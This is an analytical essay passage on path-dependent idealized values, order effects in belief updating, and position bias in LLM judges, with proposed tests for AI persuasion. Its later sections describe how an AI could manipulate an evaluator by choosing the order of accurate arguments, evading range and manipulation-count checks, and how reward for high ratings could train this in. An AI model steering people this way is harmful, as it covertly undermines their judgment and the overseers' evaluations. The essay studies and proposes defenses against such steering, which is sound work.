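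He also doubts that information can settle conflicts between values. If we can't work out what to want for its own sake from what we know now, it is unclear why we could if we knew everything. The evaluator could know exactly how each farmer and householder would suffer and still have to decide how to weigh their suffering.

Defenders of idealization therefore usually add other requirements, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood. Carlsmith asks what justifies these. Calm helps in arithmetic because it leads to more right answers, but on this view there is no right answer about value until the procedure produces one, so preferring calm reflection to passionate reflection is already a judgment about values.

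The natural solution is to let the person choose how her idealized self reflects, so if she trusts calm reflection more, that self will reflect calmly. But she may be as torn about methods as she is about farms and houses, and her choice might depend on the weather or on what she read last. This solution also protects her views about method from criticism, even though she might reasonably conclude that her favourite method was flawed if she learned that it would lead her to abandon something she cherishes.

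We might then appeal to the method she would choose if she were idealized. This is circular, because we already need a method of idealizing her to work out which one she would choose. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting system as the one the best voting system would select.

Requiring a procedure to produce a person who approves of it is too weak a test, because two procedures can pass it and produce people with opposite values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and reliably turns altruists into egoists. A procedure that includes the novel produces an egoist who is glad to have read it, and one that leaves it out may produce an altruist who is glad to have avoided it.

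Adding more checks leads to a regress. Suppose ten copies of the person think for a thousand years, and ten more review every step. One can always ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to review the reviewers, and no stopping point seems final.

The circularity would hardly matter if every plausible procedure led to the same values, because she could then choose any of them. Carlsmith's case therefore depends on whether procedures diverge. He regards this as an empirical question and guesses that individual people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started.

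### Mistakes and judgment calls

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes the sources of divergence more specifically. It divides a reflection procedure into an *environment*, which provides the options, and a *strategy*, which is how the person uses them. Gloor's favourite environment is something like a mansion on a lake, with an AI adviser that knows philosophy and can run experiments on simulated copies of the person. The person could find out, for example, what they would value if they had read the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the rationalist blog LessWrong instead of before it.

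Strategies for reflection range from conservative, where a person protects convictions she already has, to open-minded, where she tries to learn as much as possible before forming any. An open-minded strategy has to become more conservative eventually, or the reflection will never produce a result.

Gloor distinguishes two ways in which the procedure can influence the outcome. *Pitfalls* are failures that a person could avoid, at least in theory. She might ask for a simulation of different pleasures, spend centuries in it and forget why she came. An attacker might simulate her surroundings to tamper with her conclusions. *Judgment calls* are choices that can affect her conclusions without being mistakes. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may affect her values, but if she brings friends, she may come to share theirs. If she reflects in a comfortable mansion while the rest of the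 world is paused, she may lose the sense of urgency that makes some people devote their lives to fighting poverty. The order in which she meets new ideas and the way her AI adviser phrases them are also judgment calls.

In the terms used so far, admissible paths must avoid pitfalls but can differ in their judgment calls. If those paths lead to different values, the person has what Gloor calls *under-defined values*.

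Singer argues that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you ought to make a similar sacrifice to save a distant one. A rival argument holds that people may give special weight to their own families and projects. Neither order of hearing them looks like a mistake, but the order could affect which one a person accepts. Gloor mentions a model in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she reaches reflective equilibrium. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Singer's argument has a strength of 3 for her, the rival has 3.5, and settling on a principle adds 1 to its strength. If she hears Singer's argument first and settles on his principle, it outweighs the rival by 4 to 3.5. If she hears the rival first and settles on that, it outweighs Singer's by 4.5 to 3.

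She could avoid this by waiting until she has heard both arguments. The rival then wins by 3.5 to 3 in either order, and a defender of idealization can fairly say that settling early was a mistake. But suppose a third argument, with a strength of 1, supports Singer's side. If she settles after the first two arguments, the rival is at 4.5 when the third arrives, and Singer's side reaches only 4. If she waits for all three, Singer's side wins by 4 to 3.5. She hears the same arguments in the same order both times, so the result depends on when she first makes up her mind.

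She could wait until she has heard every argument, if a complete list exists. Otherwise she has to stop at some point, and Gloor thinks no stopping point is obviously correct. He also points out that setting up the procedure already requires judgment. A person may be better at judging a familiar moral question than at designing a sequence of virtual-reality experiments, so it can be reasonable to form some convictions early.

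The distinction between pitfalls and judgment calls is useful, but it can't always reduce the number of endpoints. Suppose the AI adviser puts Singer first because it has predicted that this will make the evaluator agree with him. That looks like manipulation, which we could exclude as a pitfall. But if a coin toss had put Singer first, the evaluator would have heard the same words in the same order and reached the same conclusion, so excluding manipulation doesn't remove that conclusion from the range of endpoints.

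People whose values are changing may also find it hard to tell a moral discovery from a pitfall. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people abandon all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like discovering a moral truth about sweets. An outsider would call it a pitfall, but in less absurd cases that verdict may just reflect the outsider's different values.

### Replies, and what each has to assume

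Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, can expect different paths of careful reflection to converge because they all lead toward the same truth. Sobel reports an analogy from David Enoch that explains why idealization makes sense on this view. We change a watch's batteries and clean its mechanism because there is a correct time for it to show. Two watches that start an hour apart will come to agree if their owners keep correcting them against the same time signal.

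This reply has to assume both that moral truths exist and that reflection provides such a signal. Observations can correct a bad prediction about the river, but it is less clear what would correct somebody who has reached a coherent but false view about farms and houses. If half of all admissible paths led to one view and half to an incompatible one, the procedure would miss the truth at least half the time. Convergence wouldn't prove realism either, since people might agree because they have similar minds. Still, a realist who gives up on convergence, unlike a subjectivist, keeps a standard for judging the endpoints, even if nobody knows how to apply it.

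Some subjectivists accept that a person has several ideal selves and, since each is fully informed and coherent, let the actual person decide which to follow. This fits how people choose role models, or turn down a job because of the kind of person it would make them. Carlsmith takes a similar position. He treats idealized selves as advisers a person can consult, and he thinks she has to create some of her values rather than discover them.

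This produces one answer only if the person's choice between her ideal selves does not depend on the order in which she meets them or how they present themselves. Nobody has shown that her choice is independent of these factors, and it is at least as complicated as the choice between two trolley cases. She also makes it with her actual values, which a month of conversation with an AI system may already have influenced.

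One can accept several endpoints without choosing among them, on the grounds that the differences do little harm. Carlsmith grants that a person's idealized selves might agree on a lot even if they never fully converge. For example, hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for her on almost any plausible procedure. Gloor thinks under-defined values are often harmless, especially if they don't affect a person's priorities or if she knowingly accepts that her values may be under-defined.

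This reply has to assume that the endpoints are close on the question at hand, in the sense that each ideal self would consider the other's choice nearly as good as her own. Suppose one ideal self gives houses a weight of 0.51 and farms 0.49, and another reverses the weights. If the budget could protect either all the houses or all the farms, they would make opposite choices, but each would consider the other's choice only about 4% worse than her own. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, they would still make opposite choices, but each would consider the other's about 95% worse. We can't tell from the simulations of reflective equilibrium which case is more typical of real people, because the simulations started from random positions.

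A developer can use this reply without knowing the exact endpoints if there is good reason to think they all lead to the same decision. If the town will build any plan rated above 3, it will build this one whether the evaluator would settle on 4 or 7. If the threshold is 5, the town will build the plan at 7 but not at 4, so whether the farms flood depends on where the evaluator would settle.

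## Ways to make the endpoint unique

When the endpoints differ on whether to build the flood wall, a developer might look for a change to the procedure that leaves only one. Five changes are obvious candidates, and one invented case is enough to show how each works.

An evaluator starts with a belief of 0.5 that the flood plan is worth building. She hears an argument for it with a strength of +0.8 and an argument against it with a strength of −0.8. Under the belief-adjustment rule, the argument for the plan moves her belief 80% of the way to 1, and the argument against it moves her belief 80% of the way to 0. If she hears the argument for the plan first, her belief rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.18. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.1 and then rises to 0.82. These arguments are unusually strong, which makes the gap between her final beliefs much larger than in most experiments, but the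 remedies work the same way on smaller gaps.

### Presenting everything at once

Suppose she could take in both arguments at once. If she starts at 0.5, one argument adds 0.4 and the other subtracts 0.4, so she stays at 0.5. If she starts at 0.7, the result depends on how she combines them. Applying both adjustments from 0.7 adds 0.24 and subtracts 0.56, which leaves her at 0.38. But if she first combines the two arguments into one item with a strength of zero, she stays at 0.7. Order no longer matters, but she now needs a rule for combining arguments.

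People can't read all the arguments at once, so they always reach one first. The closest the evaluator can get is to withhold judgment until she has read everything, which seemed to help the mock jurors who judged each side's evidence as a whole. But having all the information doesn't by itself prevent order effects. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw laboratory results or examination findings first, although they always received both.

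A language model can come closer. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) removes the two features that make a standard model sensitive to the order of items: the position number of each token, and the causal masking that stops earlier tokens from using later ones. It then numbers the tokens within each item consecutively to preserve word order, but starts every item from the same number. Tokens in one item also can't attend to tokens in another. Without this restriction, the model couldn't distinguish a person who loves Paris and hates London from one with the opposite tastes, because the same words would have the same positions.

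Egressy and Stühmer prove that their adapted models give identical output for every order of the items, provided that the models run at high enough numerical precision to avoid rounding differences. They had to retrain the models, which took one to four hours per model and dataset on a single GPU. Five adapted models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat ordinary models on multiple-choice questions with the options in random order.

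The disadvantage is that the model can't take one argument into account while reading another. This hardly matters for a list of possible answers, but many arguments reply to others. "The town will compensate the farmers" makes more sense to someone who knows the objection about the farms. The model can still connect the two in text that comes after both, but multiple-choice questions don't test this ability well.

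### Fixing a conventional order

A rule that the case for a plan always comes first would give 0.18, and the opposite rule would give 0.82. Either rule produces a single endpoint, but the choice between them is arbitrary, since nothing in the two arguments favours one over the other.

Conventions stop a persuader from choosing the order of the evidence and ensure that rival plans get the same treatment. They may also save money, as when a hospital examines patients before paying for laboratory tests. But fairness and lower costs don't show that the resulting judgment is the right one. A customary order also isn't neutral. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* notes that early information can narrow people's attention to what follows, and cites a study in which students acted as jurors and their tentative verdicts influenced their final ones.

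Developers can adopt a convention like this without noticing. A rubric, or scoring guide, usually lists its scores from 1 to 5. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models score texts with the scores listed in ten different orders, including the usual one. In comparisons of four answers to the same prompt, the answer that scored highest under the usual order differed from the one with the highest average across all ten orders for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these differences may only reflect ties, because whole-number scores tie more often than averages do. Still, a developer who trains a model on the winning answers would be training it partly on the order of the scores in the rubric.

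Another convention is to fix the criteria. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced contradictions between the two orders of a pair by 16.1%, which suggests that the models had been changing their criteria from one comparison to the next. But a different rubric might have led a model to favour other answers just as consistently.

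### Repeating the evidence until nothing changes

If the evaluator hears both arguments repeatedly, the effect of her starting point quickly disappears. When the positive argument comes first, each round changes a belief of *x* to 0.16 + 0.04*x*. Two people who start at 0 and 1 are at 0.16 and 0.20 after one round, and less than 0.002 apart after two.

However, the judgment never settles. In the long run, it rises to 5/6 after each positive argument and falls to 1/6 after each negative one, so her conclusion depends on which argument she heard last. The gap between the two conclusions is 0.67, slightly wider than the original 0.64.

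The starting point fades and the order effect persists because each argument wipes out 80% of her previous belief, including anything she learned from the other argument. This is an extreme case of a more general result in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, which is that people who give too little weight to their prior belief at each step show recency.

An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from hearing the same argument twice. Someone who treated each repetition as new evidence could become certain of almost anything, as with the repeated glances at the jellybean.

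A more realistic evaluator would react less each time it rereads the arguments. If their strength falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original on later readings, both orders approach 0.50. If their strength halves with each reading, the positive-first order settles at about 0.40 and the negative-first order at about 0.60, because the later readings are too weak to undo the effect of the first. Repetition can therefore give a unique endpoint, but only if the arguments lose strength at a suitable rate, and the arguments don't determine that rate.

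### Averaging over every order

Averaging the results of the two orders, 0.18 and 0.82, gives 0.50 and doesn't favour either order. With more items, a developer can average a random sample of orders. Because beliefs lie between 0 and 1, the average of 100 random orders will typically be within 0.05 of the full average, no matter how many orders there are. This answers the usual objection that trying every order takes too long. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, which would take a model six weeks at one second each. The method works better for models than for people, because a person who has heard the arguments once can't hear them afresh in another order.

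The rubric experiments suggest that a model judge may need far fewer arrangements. The ten arrangements of the scores were the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of the reverse, so each score appeared twice in every position. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, averaging over these arrangements gave a higher correlation with human ratings than using the standard order ten times, by up to 0.08. The improvement came mainly in models with a strong position bias. Three arrangements provided 70% of the overall improvement and five provided 87%, while repeating the standard order ten times provided only 8%. Ten random arrangements worked about as well as the balanced set.

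*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats consistency across repeated runs separately from position bias, because running the same prompt again can't reveal a preference for one position. Telling the models to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect. Giving them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, weakened their position preferences by about a third.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as one argument. Suppose the evaluator hears the positive argument in two halves, one about the homes upstream and one about the homes downstream. Each half has a strength of 0.553, so together they have exactly the same effect as the original. The negative argument can now come in three places:

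| Place of the negative argument | Final belief |
|---|---|
| First | 0.82 |
| Between the two halves | 0.62 |
| Last | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.54 |

The average has risen from 0.50 to 0.54, although the case for the plan is no stronger. With ever finer splitting, the average approaches 0.58. Splitting the negative argument instead would lower it towards 0.42. An advocate could exploit this by presenting one good reason as a list of twenty.

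Counting distinct facts instead of statements would help. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained small models to recognise when several reports repeat the same observation. In a version of Qwen3 without this part of the training, eight such reports moved the log-odds by an average of 1.01, enough to turn a belief of 50% into 73%. With this part included, the average shift was 0.09, or about 2 percentage points. However, the prompts stated which reports came from which. The method also wouldn't prevent splitting, because the homes upstream and the homes downstream count as distinct facts.

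The average also may not be what the evaluator would conclude. No one who hears the two original arguments and follows the rule ends at 0.50. She ends up fairly confident in either order, and the average misrepresents that confidence, which is the only result the two orders share.

### Keeping only what every order agrees on

A more cautious approach is to accept only what is true at every endpoint. Here, the evaluator's belief is between 0.18 and 0.82 at every endpoint. Unlike the average, these limits don't change when someone splits an argument, because belief is always highest when all the negative material comes first and lowest when it all comes last.

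But they don't show whether the right value is above or below 0.5, which the town needs to know to decide whether to build. The approach works better when one argument is clearly stronger than the other. If the negative argument had a strength of only −0.3, the two orders would give 0.63 and 0.87, and both would favour the plan because they are above 0.5.

The limits also depend on which paths are allowed. If the evaluator may hear the negative argument a second time, 0.18 falls to 0.036. A strict procedure might exclude the repetition as double counting, while a lenient one might allow it because it could help the evaluator understand the argument better.

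Developers can apply the same approach to model judges by showing each pair of answers in both orders, accepting verdicts that agree, and treating the rest as ties. Feng and colleagues use this two-order design, which they call a symmetrized protocol, to measure how consistent judges are. Their test has 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question and 19,500 judgments across both orders. An inexpensive model can make these judgments in under an hour for less than $7, while Feng and colleagues estimate that human judges would need 100 days and about $82,000.

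Ties are more common when the answers are closer. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, gave contradictory verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from the same model. A tie is often reasonable for similar answers, but in the flood example the evaluator has a strong opinion in each order, so calling it a tie would hide the disagreement.

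### Estimating the effect of position, and training it away

Another approach is to estimate how much a judge favours the answer in one position and subtract that from its verdicts. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model like the one in *BayesJudge*. The log-odds that a judge prefers an answer are that answer's score minus the other's, plus *b* if it comes first or minus *b* if it comes second, where *b* is the position effect.

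A developer can measure the position effect *b* by comparing the same pair in both orders, but can sometimes estimate it without reversing any pair. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and prefers the first answer each time with log-odds of 0.6. The differences between the answers' scores cancel when the three log-odds are added, so their sum, 1.8, equals 3*b*, and *b* is 0.6. If the developer only compares new models with old ones and always puts the new model first, no amount of data can separate the position effect from an improvement in the models.

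This method gives a different result from averaging. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B with log-odds of 1 and has a position effect of 2 in favor of whichever comes first. It picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when A comes second, for an average of 61%. Without the position effect, it would pick A 73% of the time. Averaging treats both answers equally but understates the judge's preference. The 73% is a better estimate of that preference if the position effect is the same for every pair, as the model assumes.

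Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 model judges, covering both orders of every pair. In tests on five order-sensitive judges, their method remained stable even when only 5% of the comparisons were in the reverse order, so a developer may not have to run every comparison in both orders. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, similarly argue that extra comparisons can't remove a systematic bias, whereas fitting a statistical model of it takes very few resources compared with a single round of judging.

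Position effects differ so much between judges that each judge needs its own estimate. On a set of article summaries, *BayesJudge* reports effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper's model adds twice the effect to the log-odds, so these judges would pick the first of two equally good summaries about 45%, 24% and 1% of the time.

Developers can also train a judge to be consistent. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained to resist the effects of answer order, length and formatting, and to give compatible verdicts whether it scores answers separately or compares them. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of order training by itself, presenting the same evidence in two orders and penalising the model for any difference between its answers. In a single training run, this reduced the average order gap by 16%, from 0.0426 to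 0.0359, but made the model more sensitive to repeated reports, with drift after eight repetitions rising from 0.075 to 0.096. Every prompt in this experiment had an exact Bayesian answer, which the training also used, but no such answer is available for how much a farm should count against a house.

### A consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that always preferred the worse of two answers would never contradict itself, even though every verdict would be wrong. Feng and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They count how many verdicts one would have to change to turn a judge's preferences into a coherent ranking, and treat that number as a lower bound on the judge's errors. For a coherent judge the lower bound is zero, but the judge could still have made any number of mistakes.

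In practice, consistency and accuracy often go together. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.89 on questions with known preferences. But these judges ranged from weak to strong, and a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency doesn't reliably predict whether a judge can recover human rankings, because judges contradict themselves mostly in close comparisons, which often matter least for the ranking.

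An LLM judge's bias toward longer answers can survive swapping their order, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. In tests reported in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equally good content.

The bias also cannot be measured from ordinary comparisons. Let *θ* be an answer's quality, *x* be 1 for elaborate answers and 0 for terse ones, and *c* be the judge's bias towards elaborate answers. Apart from position, verdicts depend only on *θ* + *cx*. If every elaborate answer were better by 1 and the bias were smaller by 1, the judge would give the same verdicts. In 48 sets of real judgments, the comparisons contained no information to separate quality from bias, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help.

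The developer therefore has to add an assumption or more data. One option is to assume that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. Corrections based on this assumption helped five cheap judges find more of the best answers in a test where it was true by design, but made results worse on two other datasets. The developer can also check the correction against a few labels from a trusted source, or show the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content, so that any preference must come from the presentation.

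Averaging the evaluator's two conclusions about the flood plan across orderings of the evidence could likewise give a stable 0.50 even if the plan is clearly good. To find out whether it is good, we would need a way to judge it that doesn't rely on her reflection, and for questions of value there may be none.

### What each remedy takes from outside the evidence

The two arguments have the same content under every remedy, so the differences between the results come from something else that the procedure adds.

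| Remedy | Result in the example | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Present everything at once | 0.50 | A rule for combining arguments |
| Fix an order | 0.18 or 0.82 | A reason to prefer that order |
| Repeat the evidence | Cycles between 1/6 and 5/6 | A stopping point, or a rate at which arguments lose force |
| Average over orders | 0.50, or up to 0.58 with splitting | A way to count arguments and a weight for each order |
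| Keep what all orders agree on | Between 0.18 and 0.82 | A list of admissible paths, and a way to decide when they disagree |

Similarly, for model judges, estimating a position effect requires assuming how that effect works, and training for consistency requires deciding which differences between prompts should not change the answer.

Some of these choices are easy to defend, such as removing order effects, since hardly anyone thinks a summary becomes better by appearing second. A particular way of counting arguments about homes and farms is harder to justify. The evaluator could choose for herself, but her choice of procedure may be as path dependent as her view of the plan. A developer could at least fix the choices before knowing which verdict they favour, which would stop a persuader from adjusting them to get a particular result. The procedure would then have a single endpoint, but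 other equally reasonable choices could have led to a different one.

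## Measuring an AI's persuasion when there are several endpoints

A developer who can't find a single endpoint may still want to know whether an AI steered the evaluator. The informed-conclusion test is little help here, because an AI that can predict the evaluator's endpoints can present the evidence in the order that leads to the one it favours, without hiding anything.

More arguments give the AI more control. Suppose the evaluator starts with a belief of 0.5 that the flood plan is worth building, then hears two arguments for it and two against. Under the belief-adjustment rule, each argument for the plan moves her belief halfway to 1, and each argument against it moves her belief halfway to 0.

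| Order of the arguments | Final belief |
|---|---|
| For, for, against, against | 0.22 |
| For, against, for, against | 0.34 |
| Against, for, for, against | 0.41 |
| For, against, against, for | 0.59 |
| Against, for, against, for | 0.66 |
| Against, against, for, for | 0.78 |

If the town builds any plan in which her confidence exceeds 0.5, the AI can determine the decision by choosing which side to present last. It could even pick the order that leaves her at 0.59, which leads to the same decision as 0.78 but looks more balanced. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer rewards a model for high ratings, training will favour whichever orders produce them.

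A replacement for the test could be based on the evaluator's conclusion, how much it differs from those she would have reached if she had seen the evidence in a different order, whether it is robust, or how the AI chose the order.

### Staying within the range

The simplest replacement is to object only when the AI moves the evaluator outside her range of endpoints, which here runs from 0.22 to 0.78. A lie that pushed her to 0.9 would fail this test. So would leaving out both arguments against the plan, which would take her to 0.88.

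Smaller deceptions can pass the test. If the AI omits one argument against the plan and puts the other between the two in favour, she ends at 0.69. If it presents all four arguments in the least favourable order and then invents a fifth in favour, she moves from 0.22 to 0.61. A developer would therefore need separate checks that the AI's statements are accurate and complete.

Even with those checks, the range test can't detect steering by order, because the range by definition includes the result of every order. The test also becomes more permissive as the range widens, which is when the choice of order matters most. It is still useful as a minimum standard, since a result well outside a carefully estimated range suggests that the AI did more than rearrange the evidence.

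### Distance from a baseline

The developer could instead compare the evaluator's conclusion with what she would have concluded if the AI had not chosen the order. If a computer shuffles the four arguments, the six patterns in the table are equally likely and her average final belief is 0.50. An AI that always ends with both arguments for the plan raises her final belief 0.28 above this average.

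A single conversation reveals little, because randomly shuffled arguments also produce 0.78 one time in six. But across 100 similar evaluators, shuffled arguments would typically produce an average within 0.02 of 0.50, so an average of 0.78 would be easy to distinguish from chance. The baseline test is therefore better for judging an AI's general behaviour than for deciding whether it steered a particular person.

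This baseline has the same problems as averaging over orders, including its sensitivity to how one divides the arguments. A random order may also explain the arguments poorly. If a reply comes before the objection it answers, the evaluator may not understand either, and an AI that puts them in a sensible order moves her away from the baseline by helping her. The developer could ask an editor with no stake in the plan to choose the order, but different editors would choose different orders. With either baseline, the distance measures how much the AI's choice of order mattered, not how much harm it did.

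### Surviving a different presentation

A conclusion passes a robustness test if it would hold under the reverse order, different wording and the best opposing case. In the example, the evaluator favours the plan at 0.78, but reversing the order would take her to 0.22, so her conclusion fails the test. If the arguments against the plan had a strength of only 0.1, the two orders would give 0.71 and 0.85, and she would favour the plan either way.

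The developer would have to show the other versions to similar people or to a model that simulates them. The test also needs a rule about who speaks last. Repeating one argument against the plan would lower the evaluator's belief from 0.78 to 0.39, so an opponent who always spoke last could make most moderate opinions look easy to overturn. Asking for one judgment after both sides have finished would help, if people respond as Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors did.

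If a conclusion passes the test, the order of the arguments alone can't have determined its direction, even if the AI tried to exploit that order. A failure is harder to interpret, because a conclusion reached from randomly ordered arguments can be just as fragile. The test is therefore more useful for deciding how much to rely on a rating than for deciding whether the AI did something wrong. For example, a developer could give fragile ratings less weight in training.

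### Changing the AI's goal

A process test checks whether the AI would have presented the evidence in the same order if it had favoured the other conclusion. This is hard to find out for a human advocate, but a developer can run a model twice with the same evidence and the same evaluator's questions, changing only the conclusion the model has to promote. If the order changes with the goal, the model is choosing it for its effect.

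The size of that effect is

*S* = E[*b* | the AI favours the plan] − E[*b* | the AI opposes the plan]

where *b* is the evaluator's final belief and the arguments are the same in both cases. Suppose the model uses only the two extreme orders. It ends with the arguments for the plan in 80% of conversations when it favours the plan and in 30% when it opposes it. The two orders lead to beliefs 0.56 apart, so *S* is half of 0.56, or 0.28. Calculating *S* requires no view about which endpoint is correct and no average over every possible order.

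The comparison has to keep the evidence fixed, since an honest adviser who opposed the plan because of a new engineering report would have good reason to present the case differently.

A fixed rule can also pass while having a large effect. An AI that always describes costs before benefits has an *S* of zero, yet it leads this evaluator to 0.78 every time. If the developer adopted the rule because it gets plans approved, the developer has steered the evaluator, so the same question applies to their choice of rule.

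In practice, a new instruction may also fail to replace a goal the model acquired in training. A model that has learned to seek high ratings might keep doing so when a prompt tells it to argue for a low one. The developer might then have to train two versions with opposite rewards and compare them, which would cost much more than changing a prompt.

### Every speaker has to choose some order

One could object that it is unfair to blame an AI for choosing an order, since nobody can say everything at once. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "nudges" in a similar way. A nudge changes how people see their options without removing any, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way.

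Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that this stretches the idea of design too far. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner, so urban planning isn't inevitable. Koralus also argues that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest, so for many choices a large number of equivalent descriptions lead to about the same result. He accepts that some effects are hard to avoid, since even a form that asks people both whether they accept the pension plan and whether they reject it could have an order effect.

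The process test allows the order of the evidence to affect the conclusion, as long as the order doesn't depend on which conclusion the speaker wants. An AI can meet this requirement by choosing the order at random, following a rule that someone set in advance for other reasons, or letting the evaluator decide what to hear next.

Koralus also worries that people who each receive a different personalised nudge have no shared experience to discuss or criticise. This applies to the order of arguments too. Users can notice and complain if an AI always puts costs first, but if it chooses the most effective order for each user, nobody sees the pattern without comparing many conversations.

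### Judging the means of influence

Most existing accounts of manipulation also look at how the influence works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, in ways likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of her decision-making.

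An AI that gives the evaluator four sound arguments in the most effective order seems to fit both definitions, because it provides good reasons and also exploits a recency effect. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because many conversations contain both kinds of influence. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. The evidence there can at least be separated from the shaming, but when an AI steers by order, the same sentences provide the good reasons and produce the recency effect.

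The training principles in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) come closer to covering this case. Presenting counterevidence counts in a model's favour, and undisclosed nudging toward a conclusion is a violation. An AI that presents both sides in an order chosen to favour one, without disclosing this, satisfies the first principle but breaks the second. Someone who reads a single transcript will see the counterevidence but may be unable to detect the nudging.

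Other accounts rely on how the person regards her new opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, includes a rubric for deciding whether a user has inappropriately adopted an AI's values. A changed view counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. This is a reasonable way to recognise someone who has simply deferred to the AI. But the same evaluator could meet all three conditions whether she ended up rating the plan 7 or 4.

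People's feelings about a conversation can also be unreliable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made. The share of false claims barely correlated with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. If people have this much trouble noticing false statements, they probably won't notice that someone chose the order of true ones for its effect.

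Disclosure would make the person's verdict more informative. According to the account of autonomy that Jones and Bergen describe, a manipulated person who reflects on her decision feels "played" and can't make sense of her own motives. The developer could tell the evaluator that the AI put the objections first because people like her then tend to approve, and ask whether she stands by her rating. If she doesn't, the order probably influenced her in a way she rejects. But she might also become too suspicious and discount good arguments.

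### Helping people reflect

An AI could help the evaluator work out her own conclusion instead of arguing for one. Koralus proposes systems modeled on Socratic dialogue that ask questions and support open-ended inquiry. He wants users to keep ownership of their judgments, even when a conversation changes their views about what is true or what to do. Such systems could be extended to help people toward reflective equilibrium by pointing out conflicts in their views.

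This would remove some familiar kinds of manipulation, but the order of the questions could still influence the evaluator. An AI that asks about a flooded farm before a flooded house may lead her to a different principle than one that starts with the house. The order of cases had this effect in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations. The evaluator may also be less likely to suspect influence if she has stated every step of the argument herself.

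The process test also works for questions. The developer can give the AI opposite goals and check whether its questions or their order change. An AI that supports reflection should also let the user choose the next case, return to an earlier one, or ask how the discussion might have gone from another starting point. These options give her more influence over which equilibrium she reaches, though they don't guarantee that there is only one.

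### What the persuasion experiments compared

Experiments on AI persuasion have used different baselines, so their results mean different things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered public policies, investments or health supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option, and the rest read cards that also favoured one option. The results therefore compare a persuasive conversation with one-sided reading, not with a balanced account.

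The study measured the model's use of manipulative techniques separately from its effects on people. The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in two conditions. In the first, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the second, they told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative technique in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed people's beliefs about policy more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. The instructions to manipulate did increase some effects on beliefs about investments and supplements.

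Counting manipulative techniques is therefore an unreliable way to measure how much influence an AI has. The study counted eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It did not count the order of arguments, so an AI that presented accurate arguments in the most effective order could have received a perfect score.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Relative to that group, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised ratings by 8.3 points, and AI systems raised them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

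This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people in text conversations, but it doesn't show whether the change brought anyone closer to an informed view. The comparison group had a neutral chat with no arguments about the policy, and the other participants heard only one side before their second rating. A 13-point shift could have moved them toward, across or out of their range of endpoints.

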